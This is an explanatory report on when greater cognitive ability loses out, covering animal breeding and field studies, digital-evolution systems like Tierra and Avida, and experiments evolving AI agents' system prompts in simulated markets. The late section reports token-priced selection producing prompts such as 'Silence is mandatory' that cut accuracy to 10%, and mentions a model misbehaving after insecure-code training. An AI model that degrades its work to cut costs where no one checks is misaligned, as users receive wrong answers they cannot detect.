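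The reply answers the claim that some fish never fed. It is weaker on preferences and motivation, because small experiments can easily miss real differences. Later tests of other skills are therefore better evidence than more argument about the first. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, trained 96 females to find food under either a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Large-brained and small-brained females learned the first colour equally well. The large-brained females learned the new colour faster after a switch, but after most switches they made more mistakes on the first trial, apparently because they remembered the old colour better. Neither group got better at switching with practice. A 15% larger brain seems to have improved learning and memory without producing a new strategy.

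Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, tested whether large-brained guppies make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting food more efficiently. They found no significant difference in either, although the digestion test pooled the fish into twelve samples and could have missed a modest one. Large-brained females grew more slowly as juveniles than small-brained females. They were about the same size at two years, but a young guppy that stays small for longer may be less likely to survive.

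The benefits of a larger brain appeared when there were predators. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 guppies, half large-brained and half small-brained, in each of six artificial streams. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator, to each stream and counted the survivors weekly for about three months.

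| Large-brained compared with small-brained guppies | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Gut size | 8% smaller | 20% smaller |
| Juvenile growth | Slower | No clear difference |
| Survival with a predator | 50.2% against 43.6% | 38.3% against 40.0% (no clear difference) |

Large-brained males may have gained no survival benefit because they are also more colourful, and colour attracts predators as well as mates. Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive to the end of the experiment. If fitness were survival multiplied by the number of offspring per survivor, having 13% fewer offspring would cancel this advantage. The researchers didn't count offspring, so the experiment couldn't show which effect was larger. They also gave the fish nearly as much food as they could eat, which made a large brain less of a burden than it would be in a hungry population.

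### Breeding fruit flies for learning

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability instead of brain size. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one made bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour to avoid therefore left more offspring. After about 15 generations, the selected populations were markedly better than unselected ones at learning which flavour to avoid. They also did better with new flavours, so they had not merely evolved a dislike of one fruit.

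In 2003 Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from the fly populations selected for learning did consistently worse than larvae from the unselected populations when competing for limited food. The flies had this disadvantage even if they never used their improved ability to learn. Crossing the selected populations with each other should have repaired any damage from inbreeding, but it did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding was not the cause.

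Forming memories can also harm an animal. In 2005 Mery and Kawecki reported that flies made to form long-term memories were less able to survive drying out. A simpler form of memory, which doesn't require the fly to make new proteins, had no such effect. Both experiments found harm under harsh conditions, and it might not have appeared in a laboratory with plenty of food and water. Learning helped adults choose where to lay eggs, but in a crowded population with too little food, selection for learning could have left fewer larvae alive to become adults.

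### Brains that use less energy

Judaš and colleagues cite research on six rodent and primate species in which energy use per neuron varied by only about 40%, with a billion neurons using roughly 6 kilocalories a day. Energy use per neuron seems to be more flexible in insects.

*Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, 2026) measured the oxygen used by brains removed from workers of eleven species of seed-eating ants. In one of the species with the smallest workers, the brain accounted for 38% of the ant's resting energy use, a larger share than in an adult human. In the species with the largest workers, it accounted for 6%. The small ants had larger brains for their body size, and each gram of brain used about ten times as much energy. Perl, Coto and colleagues suggest that small workers have to do much the same jobs as large ones with less brain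 tissue, so their tissue may have to work harder.

Ant species from more recently evolved branches generally used less energy per gram of brain. The largest brain in the study weighed 0.229 mg and used 1.64 microwatts, while a brain half that size from another species used 1.76 microwatts. This suggests that selection can reduce a brain's energy use without shrinking it, much as cheaper computing makes a more capable AI agent worthwhile for smaller stakes. But Perl and colleagues did not test what the ants could learn, so the brains that used less energy might also do less. They also measured the brains outside the body, and eleven species is a small sample for inferring an evolutionary trend.

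### Correlation across species and causes within one

Most of the evidence on brain costs comes from comparing species, which rarely shows what caused what. For example, large-brained primates tend to live in larger groups, but González-Forero and Gardner (2018) point out that group life may favour bigger brains, or bigger brains may make larger groups possible. General intelligence makes the cause harder to identify, because an animal that evolved a large brain to find food may also become better at managing relationships. In the bird data that van Schaik and colleagues discuss, most correlations between brain size and social life nearly disappeared once the analysis included parental provisioning. Social life may have mattered less than people thought, or provisioning may be a more precise measure of the same abilities.

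A breeding experiment is much better at showing causes, because the researchers decide which animals reproduce. If all three large-brained guppy populations change in the same way, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the cause could still be something that changed along with the brain. Selecting for brain size also made the guppies more exploratory and less easily stressed, and either trait might have helped the females escape predators.

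Results from one species may not apply to others. Larger brains go with smaller guts in guppies, and in comparisons among cichlid fish and among frogs and toads, but there is little or no sign of this in birds and mammals. The guppies' brains differed by only 9–15%, while birds and mammals have brains about ten times as large, for their body size, as cold-blooded vertebrates do. The experiments show that even a small increase has drawbacks, but not how those drawbacks change over a tenfold increase.

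*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulated how females divide energy between brain, reproductive and other tissue as they grow. The simulation reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species, including the tripling of brain size over four million years. Selection in the model favoured fertility and never favoured large brains directly. Brain size increased because it had become genetically correlated with fertility. This happened only under certain conditions, including that individuals had to solve difficult problems to get food and could keep learning usefully for a long time. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' brains instead. The model leaves out males and sexual reproduction, and a different model might fit the same fossils, so it shows only that large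 brains could have evolved this way.

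## Where in nature does cognition lose to other strategies?

Biologists have two hypotheses about how brain size evolves in harsh places, such as those with long winters. The expensive-brain hypothesis predicts smaller brains wherever food regularly runs short. The cognitive-buffer hypothesis predicts larger ones, because an animal that can change its behaviour can look for different food, remember where it hid some, or avoid an unfamiliar danger. Van Schaik and colleagues treat the two as complementary, since one concerns the energy a brain needs and the other the benefits it provides. The balance can therefore differ between groups of animals.

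### Scarce and seasonal food

Among lemurs, lorises and their relatives, species from more seasonal habitats tend to have smaller brains for their body size. But *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) notes that evidence from the same group of primates also supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis. A 2012 study of Old World monkeys and apes by Janneke van Woerden and colleagues shows how both findings can be right. It compared changes in a habitat's vegetation over the year with changes in the animals' energy intake. Larger-brained species had steadier intakes, and their diets varied less than the vegetation around them. Large brains seem to help these primates keep eating through the lean season, and species that can't keep eating don't have large brains.

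Frogs have fewer options, because most can't travel far to find food. Luo and colleagues examined the brains of 171 male frogs from 30 Chinese species. Species had smaller brains for their body size where temperature varied more over the year, although this result was only barely statistically significant in the simplest analysis. Variable rainfall and long dry seasons had no clear effect. Luo and colleagues suggest that cold seasons leave frogs with too few insects to support a large brain.

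In *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?*, Song, Griesser and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this kind of measure can't separate a lack of food from low temperature. They estimated the food supply from satellite readings of plant growth and found no link between brain size and seasonal changes in that supply across 350 species. Plant growth is a crude measure of what a frog eats, so they may have missed a real effect. But cold-blooded animals also use less energy when they are cold and inactive, so their needs may fall along with their food supply.

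A third study suggests that the length of the inactive period matters more. Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions*, estimated how many days a year were too cold for each of 116 frog and toad species to be active, and found a range from almost none to about 250. Species with longer inactive periods had smaller brains, more body fat and larger testes for their size. On average, males used up about half their fat during this period while their testes doubled in size, so they were preparing to breed without eating. The correlation with brain size was modest (−0.31), so inactivity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in brain size left after allowing for body size.

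Food can also be scarce on islands. *Myotragus balearicus*, an extinct dwarf relative of goats and sheep, lived on Majorca. *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues, 2025) puts its brain at 44% of the size expected for an even-toed hoofed mammal of its weight. The island had no predators, and the reduction particularly affected the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement. Scarce food and safety are therefore both possible causes.

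The size of the reduction depends on which animals are used for comparison. *Myotragus* had a brain only about 17% smaller than those of related mainland animals from the Late Miocene, more than five million years ago, so it may have inherited much of the reduction from a mainland ancestor. Other island animals also don't fit the pattern well. *Hoplitomeryx*, a five-horned ruminant from an ancient island that is now part of Italy, had a brain 68% of the expected size, compared with 63% for a wild sheep that lives on the mainland today. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports that the fox's brain became larger relative to its body.

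### Senses that no longer pay

The Mexican tetra is a small river fish, and some populations have lived in dark caves for so long that they have lost their eyes. In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated how much energy sighted tetras use for vision, counting both the eyes and the brain tissue that processes what they see. Vision took up about 15% of resting energy use in a one-gram fish and about 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, and it would be of no use to them in a dark cave.

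Saving energy may not fully explain why cavefish lost their eyes. Experiments on embryos suggest that some of the genetic signals that give cavefish more taste buds also make their eyes degenerate. A better sense of taste is useful in the dark, so selection for taste could have removed the eyes as a side effect. Cavefish also sense vibrations in the water better than river fish do, so they lost one ability and improved others rather than becoming less capable overall.

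Some bats seem to have lost brain tissue more generally. Bats that weave between branches have to process more information than bats that fly fast through open air. Kamran Safi, Marc Seid and Dina Dechmann reported in 2005 that manoeuvrable bats had evolved larger brains than their common ancestor, and fast-flying bats smaller ones. They inferred the ancestor's brain size from living species, so fossils would be a better test.

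### Tough bodies and many young

An animal can also survive a hard winter without clever behaviour. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) compared 1,280 bird species that stay in one region all year. In most of the world, relative brain size clustered around a single average. In the coldest and least predictable regions, many species had large brains, some had very small ones, and almost none were in between. Fristoe and Botero drew 10,000 random samples from the worldwide list of species and found that chance was very unlikely to produce this gap. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions but leave for the winter had no such gap, which suggests that winter causes it.

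The large-brained residents include crows, owls and woodpeckers. Many large-brained northern birds hide food for later, search for it in groups, or switch between ways of finding it. The small-brained residents include grouse, which can eat buds, twigs and conifer needles. This food is easy to find even in deep snow, but digesting it takes a large gut that uses a lot of energy. Small-brained residents also have large bodies, which hold more fat and withstand cold better, and they lay many eggs, so their numbers can recover after a bad winter.

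Small-brained birds are almost absent from the harshest regions if they have small bodies or breed slowly, although slow breeders with small brains are common in the tropics. Medium-sized brains are missing from the harshest regions. Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain may be too small to solve the problems of winter, but still use so much energy that the bird can't also support a large gut and lay many eggs. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not measure how many birds of each type died.

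Even in these regions, the large-brained strategy is the more common of the two. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* found that birds in more variable environments generally have larger brains, as the cognitive-buffer hypothesis predicts, although in some groups the environment explained little of the variation in brain size. The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from animals people have released in new places. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 introductions of birds around the world and found that species with larger brains were more likely to establish themselves. According to van Schaik and colleagues, other studies have found the same for mammals, reptiles and amphibians.

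This is stronger evidence than a correlation between brains and climate, because the birds' brain sizes evolved before they arrived. But it also means a large brain can be useful in a changeable place without having evolved there. Fristoe and Botero cite earlier work showing that large-brained bird groups evolved in fairly stable environments and later spread to variable ones. Harsh winters may have determined which birds could stay, rather than making any of them more intelligent.

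### Slow breeding and extinction

Larger-brained species breed slowly, which becomes dangerous when something starts killing them faster. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues studied 474 mammal species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016), using their status on the Red List of threatened species as a measure of risk. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a direct link between two traits from links that run through other traits. Larger-brained species had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, both of which were associated with a higher risk of extinction. Brain size had no direct effect on risk, except among primates, where larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk.

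A cleverer animal can lose out if it breeds too slowly. Suppose hunters kill 15% of a population every year. A species that would otherwise grow by 30% a year can replace its losses, but one that would grow by only 10% will die out. To survive, the slower species would have to be clever enough to cut its losses to about 9%. In the study, the link between slow breeding and extinction risk held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It did not appear among 40 species threatened by habitat loss alone, but that sample may have been too small to show it.

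Evidence from earlier extinctions, however, suggests that mammals with larger brains were more likely to survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Relative to body size, the living species' brains were 53% larger after adjusting for differences between the main groups of mammals, and 14% larger after adjusting for the whole family tree. The smaller figure is probably safer, because close relatives tend to have similar brains and similar fates. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes research by Eric Abelson on carnivores over the past 40 million years. For most of them, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, though it made little difference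 for the largest tenth.

Abelson's explanation is that humans have changed which animals go extinct. That can't be the whole explanation, because human hunting is also one of the main suspected causes of the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied. Perhaps people now kill animals and destroy habitats so quickly that slow breeders can't keep up, however clever they are. Early hunters may also have already wiped out many of the small-brained species that were easiest to kill. In birds, large brains don't seem to increase extinction risk, and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest this is because many birds have help in feeding their young.

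### Better learners that did worse

All of this evidence compares species. A few researchers have instead tested how well individual animals learn, released them, and recorded what happened.

Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, tested young pheasants they had raised from hatching. Each bird learned which wells on a board contained a mealworm. These were the wells furthest from the door in 2014 and the wells with blue borders in 2015. The researchers then put the worms in the other wells, recorded how quickly each bird changed its choices, and released the birds into woodland and farmland with foxes and other predators. Of 154 birds, 76 were still alive after 60 days, and the survivors had been about 30% slower to change their choices than the birds that died.

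Heavy birds that learned the original task quickly were more likely to survive than those that learned it slowly, but the reverse was true of light birds. Heavier birds may have been dominant, and so better able to use a feeding place once they had learned about it.

Flexibility may not have helped because the site had 36 feeders stocked with grain outside the release pen. A pheasant that found one good feeder and kept using it would have had plenty to eat, and would have met fewer predators than one that went looking for alternatives. Birds that changed their choices quickly had also been more exploratory as chicks. But they did not visit more feeders, and exploration did not predict survival, so this explanation remains a guess.

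The result itself is also uncertain. When Madden and colleagues analysed the two years separately, the effect was statistically significant only in 2014. They measured speed as the improvement between a bird's first 15 choices and its last 15, so a bird that worked out the change almost immediately could have counted as slow. Pheasants' scores are also not very consistent across different versions of the same kind of test. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* gives a repeatability of only 0.04 to 0.26, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

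Success is easier to measure in bumblebees, because they bring food back to a nest where researchers can record it. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017), in *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, tested how quickly 85 bees learned to associate a colour with food, then tagged them electronically and let them forage outdoors. The 49 bees that became regular foragers made 4,619 trips. Fast and slow learners collected pollen and nectar at similar rates and made about the same number of trips a day, but the fast learners foraged on fewer days, so the slow learners brought back more food over their lives. Most bees foraged every day until they disappeared, so the fast learners had probably died sooner.

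An earlier study by Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka found the opposite. Its slowest-learning colonies collected 40% less nectar than its fastest. Raine and Chittka removed the bees they tested and measured how well the remaining nestmates foraged, so Evans and colleagues had better evidence about individuals. Raine and Chittka's colonies also foraged in a city centre, whereas Evans and colleagues worked in a more rural area, where learning quickly may have made little difference to how much food a bee could find. A loss of flexibility probably didn't harm the fast learners, since *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees* found that quick learners were no worse at changing what they had learned.

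Most studies of this kind have found that better learners fare better. Among those Madden and colleagues list, striped mice that escaped quickly from a maze were more likely to survive to the breeding season, and female magpies with higher test scores reproduced more successfully. They knew of only one earlier negative result. They also suspect that researchers who think of slow learning as "poor" performance are less likely to look for its advantages or publish them, so the published studies may overstate how often better learners fare better.

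### When does learning evolve at all?

The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens showed in 2009 that environmental change can make learning more or less useful, depending on the kind of change. Learning becomes more useful when the best action differs from one generation to the next, because animals can't rely on inherited behaviour, but less useful when conditions change so quickly that past experience is a bad guide to the present. The common explanation that learning evolves because environments change is therefore too simple.

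A simplified version of their argument needs only four quantities. Let f be the proportion of generations in which the usual action is best, and r the probability that an animal's own experience points to the best action. Let G be what the animal gains by choosing correctly, and c what it spends on learning, including time and early mistakes. An animal that always takes the usual action gains fG on average, and one that follows its experience gains rG − c. Learning is therefore favoured only if

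(r − f)G > c

With G = 10 and c = 1, the results are as follows.

| How often the usual action is best (f) | How often experience is right (r) | Fixed behaviour gains | Learning gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 90% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 65% | 6.0 | 5.5 |

In the top row, learning would lose even if it took no effort, because a fixed rule is right more often than experience is. In the bottom row, experience is slightly better than the rule, but not by enough to justify the effort of learning. G also matters. If every flower is full of nectar, a bee gains little by knowing which are best, so even very reliable experience may not be worth the effort. For the pheasants, r for any new lesson may have been high, but they had little to gain from switching because the same feeders were full every day.

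Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory by letting fruit flies evolve for 30 generations. They used Mery and Kawecki's task, in which one of two flavours is bitter at first. But in each generation they kept only the eggs laid on one flavour, which made that flavour the right choice. This let them vary how often the right flavour stayed the same from one generation to the next and how often the flies' experience pointed to it. Flies became better at learning when experience was reliable and the right flavour kept changing, and worse when experience was unreliable and the right flavour stayed the same.

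In 2014 the researchers reported a second experiment, in which they paired the bitter taste with a colour, a smell, or both, and made some pairings more reliable than others. After 40 generations, flies for which smell had been the reliable guide were better at learning about smells and worse at learning about colours. Selection had changed what the flies learned well, not just how well they learned overall. Both experiments show that these patterns of change are enough to make learning evolve or decline, but they can't show how common each pattern is in nature, because the researchers set the patterns themselves.

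### Conditions under which cognition loses

Suppose two competitors differ mainly in how well they can learn or solve problems. Taken together, the theory and the animal evidence suggest that the less capable one is likely to do better where at least one of these conditions is strong enough to outweigh the benefits of greater ability:

- The same action is nearly always best, so a fixed rule is right at least as often as a learner.
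- Experience is a poor guide, because feedback is unreliable or out of date by the time anyone can use it.
- Good choices gain little more than bad ones, for example because resources are plentiful.
- The ability costs as much to maintain in lean periods as in good ones, and doesn't bring in enough extra to cover this.
- Something simpler, such as large reserves or a tough body, solves the same problem for less.
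- Losses are frequent and hard to avoid, so quick replacement matters more than the survival of each individual.
- The more capable competitor has enough ability to be expensive, but not enough to solve the problem.

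## What happens when populations of programs are put under selection?

Breeding experiments with animals are slow, and selecting for one trait tends to change others. A computer program that copies itself can go through thousands of generations in one experiment, and the researcher can decide exactly what a program needs in order to reproduce. Researchers first ran such experiments with very short programs. In 2026 one group ran a similar experiment with AI agents, letting the agents' system prompts evolve.

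### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The program calculated its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end, reserved that much memory, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The simulator introduced occasional errors. Once programs filled about 80% of the memory, the simulator began deleting them roughly in order of age, though programs whose instructions often failed were deleted sooner.

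A program could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code, which made parasites possible. A single mutation could turn the marker for the original program's copying code into the marker for the program's end. The mutated program calculated its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but near a full-length program they ran its copying code, and they had only 45 instructions to copy.

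The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space. When Ray switched off mutation and ran the two types together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles. Parasites displaced hosts until many parasites had no host within reach. Those parasites failed to reproduce and died, and the hosts recovered.

With mutation switched on, some 79-instruction programs evolved immunity to the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite later appeared that could exploit them. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, driving the parasites extinct. The 61-instruction programs that spread next could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions later invaded by capturing the processor as it passed from one neighbour to the next.

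The 45-instruction parasite in Tierra could do less by itself than its ancestor, and it spread by using neighbouring programs' code for what it couldn't do. A small AI model distilled from a large one also depends on abilities that somebody else paid to develop. But the distilled model keeps working if the large model disappears, whereas the parasite needs a living host every time it reproduces.

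### Why programs shrink or grow

Tierra gives each program a slice of processor time in turn, and Ray could set how the slice depended on the program's length. Suppose a program has L instructions, takes e steps to copy each one, and receives a slice proportional to L^s. The number of turns it needs to produce one offspring is then proportional to

eL / L^s = eL^(1 − s)

If s is 0, every program gets the same slice, and shorter programs reproduce faster because they have less to copy. If s is 1, length cancels out and only efficiency matters. If s is greater than 1, longer programs have the advantage.

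Ray (1995) reported in *Complex Structures* that when every program got the same slice of processor time, evolution shortened a program of 82 instructions to as few as 23 within 400 generations. Other runs stopped at 24, 26, 35 or 43. The programs with 35 and 43 instructions were the most efficient. They copied three instructions before checking whether they had finished, while the original program checked after every instruction.

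| Program length | Steps to copy itself | Steps per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 82 (the original) | 688 | 8.39 |
| 43 | 143 | 3.33 |
| 24 | 95 | 3.96 |

With equal slices of processor time, the 24-instruction program reproduces about 1.5 times as fast as the 43-instruction one. With slices proportional to program length, the 43-instruction program would reproduce about 1.2 times as fast as the shorter one. The two evolved in separate runs and never competed, but the figures show how the rule for allocating processor time could determine which program reproduces faster.

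Ray's earlier experiments with other settings only partly fit the formula. When long programs received extra time, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. When length was neutral, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a very long time, until programs of 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced them. Tierra set no task except reproduction, so these longer programs were not necessarily more capable.

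### Paying for harder functions in Avida

Avida, a later system, gives extra processor time to programs that solve problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, filled it with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. A program's share of processor time was proportional to its length multiplied by its merit, and it could raise its merit by performing any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions doubled its merit, while the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every position where they agree, multiplied it by 32.

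Each program received time in proportion to its length, as in Tierra when s is 1, so its rate of reproduction was proportional to its merit divided by e. Spare instructions therefore did little to slow a program down. The original program had 50 instructions, of which 35 were spare, and evolution could turn those into something useful.

When all nine functions earned a reward, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations produced more variants (an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million). Selection doesn't preserve part of a complex function if only the whole function earns a reward. Rewarding simpler functions kept useful code in the population. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served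 simpler functions.

No particular simpler function was essential. In another 360 populations, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two simpler functions, and EQU still evolved in 34%. But the reward for EQU itself mattered a great deal. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved it, the mutation responsible would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded, usually because it broke a simpler function or made copying less efficient.

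These programs became more complex only where the researchers rewarded both complexity and the intermediate steps toward it; competition alone did not make them more complex. Human developers can do without rewards for those steps, since they can work for years on an ability that brings no reward until it is finished.

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) distinguishes experiments that reward programs for a task from those where programs only have to survive. The Avida experiment is of the first type, which resembles the breeder scenario, and Tierra is of the second, which resembles the ecosystem scenario. Yet even in Tierra, Ray's rule for dividing processor time largely determined whether programs shrank.

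### A market for arithmetic

Users pay for a language model's work by the token, so a market can also favour agents that do less work. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with populations of 20 agents. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents had a tool for submitting the answer but no calculator. The model's reasoning mode was off, so any working had to appear in the agent's ordinary output.

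Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each output token instead. An agent whose balance fell below zero was removed from the population. Claude then created a replacement by rewriting, "with variation", the prompt of a survivor chosen at random from the five most profitable.

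No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, and Claude did not know the rule when it rewrote the prompts. The agents therefore could not adapt on purpose, and only the mix of prompts in the population could change.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control with copying and variation but no selection. Two agents chosen at random left each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents took their places. Each condition had ten runs.

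| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. In the first, an agent that was right 37% of the time would lose an average of 215 units a round, and it would need to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, an agent that used 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round, and it would need to use no more than 100 to break even. By the last round, the average agent was earning about 70 units a round in the first market but still losing about 60 in the second, so token use might have fallen further if the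 experiment had continued.

### What the neutral control adds

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with selection, but it also rose from 38% to 67% in the control, so selection may not explain the whole improvement. With only ten runs, the control's increase could be chance. Or Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and more elaborate prompts may lead to more careful work. In the Price equation, such a tendency belongs to the copying term, not the selection term.

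A fairer measure of selection's effect is therefore the difference from the control in the last round. Fining errors left accuracy 27 percentage points above the control, and charging for tokens left it 57 points below. Both differences were statistically significant. The fall is more convincing, because it happened despite any tendency for rewriting to improve accuracy. Token use also rose where errors were fined, but not significantly more than in the control, so selection may not have caused that increase.

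The control replaced two agents a round, while the first market replaced fewer than one, so Claude had more than twice as many chances to rewrite prompts in the control. The control may therefore exaggerate how much of the market's rise in accuracy came from rewriting.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the second market even though that market never rewarded wrong answers over right ones. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, so selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between them was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Language models usually do better at difficult arithmetic if they write out the intermediate steps, which uses tokens.

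The Price equation shows how selection can change a trait that has no effect on fitness. Let t be the number of tokens an agent uses and p its accuracy, and suppose that fitness depends only on tokens, so that w = a − bt, with a and b both positive. Then

Cov(w, p) = Cov(a − bt, p) = −b × Cov(t, p)

Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula for fitness, but selection still lowers average accuracy. Agents that use more tokens are more accurate, so Cov(t, p) is positive and Cov(w, p) is negative.

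The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral control (0.78), so selection did not create it. It comes from how this model does arithmetic, and a different set-up could weaken or remove it. With a calculator, for example, an agent could be accurate while writing very little.

Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a well-known correlation, but others are much harder to predict. They mention an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Similarly, guppies became more exploratory when researchers bred them for larger brains. A buyer who selects for one trait may therefore change another without noticing, particularly if nobody measures it.

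### Surviving lineages and their prompts

Pilgrim and colleagues began each run with 20 differently worded prompts, so they could trace every later agent back to one of them. Some lineages disappear by chance even without selection, and on average only 6.7 remained at the end of the control runs. In the market where tokens had a price, the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from the same original prompt. About the same number of agents were replaced in that market as in the control, so selection is the likely reason for the difference.

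Fining errors left more surviving lineages, 5.1 on average. Accuracy reached 94% after only about 19 replacements per run, so several of the original prompts must have been good enough for their descendants to survive.

Where errors cost money, surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and to "double-check your calculations". Where tokens cost money, they included lines like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". These instructions saved tokens by suppressing the working that the model needed to get the answer right. A developer who read them would probably have spotted the problem, but if selection had acted on a model's weights instead, there would have been no readable instructions to check.

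### If accuracy and tokens both had a price

The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers had adjusted some of the experiment's settings in a pilot. The agents did not trade, communicate or set prices. The most important limit is that the market paid for every answer, right or wrong. An agent that was wrong nine times out of ten earned as much per answer as one that was always right, which few customers would accept if they could check. The collapse in accuracy is therefore evidence about markets where nobody checks the work, or where checking doesn't affect payment. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where users verify results, but note that in some fields users can't or don't.

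No condition priced both traits, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest this as a follow-up. Their results allow a rough prediction. Let F be the fine for an error and let each token cost 1 unit. An agent's average earnings per round are then

100 − F(1 − p) − t

If we treat the final averages from the two markets as two types of agent, one is right 94% of the time and uses 443 tokens, and the other is right 10% of the time and uses 160. The accurate type uses 283 more tokens and is right 84 percentage points more often, so by the same break-even calculation as for the expensive and cheap agents earlier in the report, it does better if F is above 283/0.84, or about 337 units. The payment per answer would also have to be more than 100 units, because at 100 units and the original fine of 500, both types would go bankrupt within three rounds.

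A mixed-price experiment could test whether populations switch from brief agents to accurate ones at about that fine. Near the switching point, some runs might also end with brief agents and others with accurate ones. With a fine of 337, the combined charges for errors and tokens would be about 463 units a round for either type, but about 522 for the average starting agent, with 37% accuracy and 310 tokens. A population could therefore improve by moving toward either type, and chance differences among the first 20 prompts might decide which.

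The most useful result would be a third type of agent that is both accurate and brief. A correlation of 0.82 means token use accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy between agents, which leaves some room for prompts that get more right answers from the same number of tokens. If selection produced such prompts, pricing both accuracy and brevity would do more than shift the population between cheap agents and capable ones. Otherwise, buyers would have to accept the trade-off until somebody improved the model.

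### Cooperation over generations

An earlier experiment applied selection to language-model agents but had no neutral control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one player can give resources to another, who receives twice as much as the giver loses. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its resources. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a gift directly, but it could see how generous its current partner had recently been to someone else.

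After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents knew the rules and that only the best half would continue, so they could plan for selection. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell slightly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even Claude agents developed strong cooperation in only three of five runs. Agents in those three runs gave away 50–54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may fail below some initial level of generosity, though five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold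 exists.

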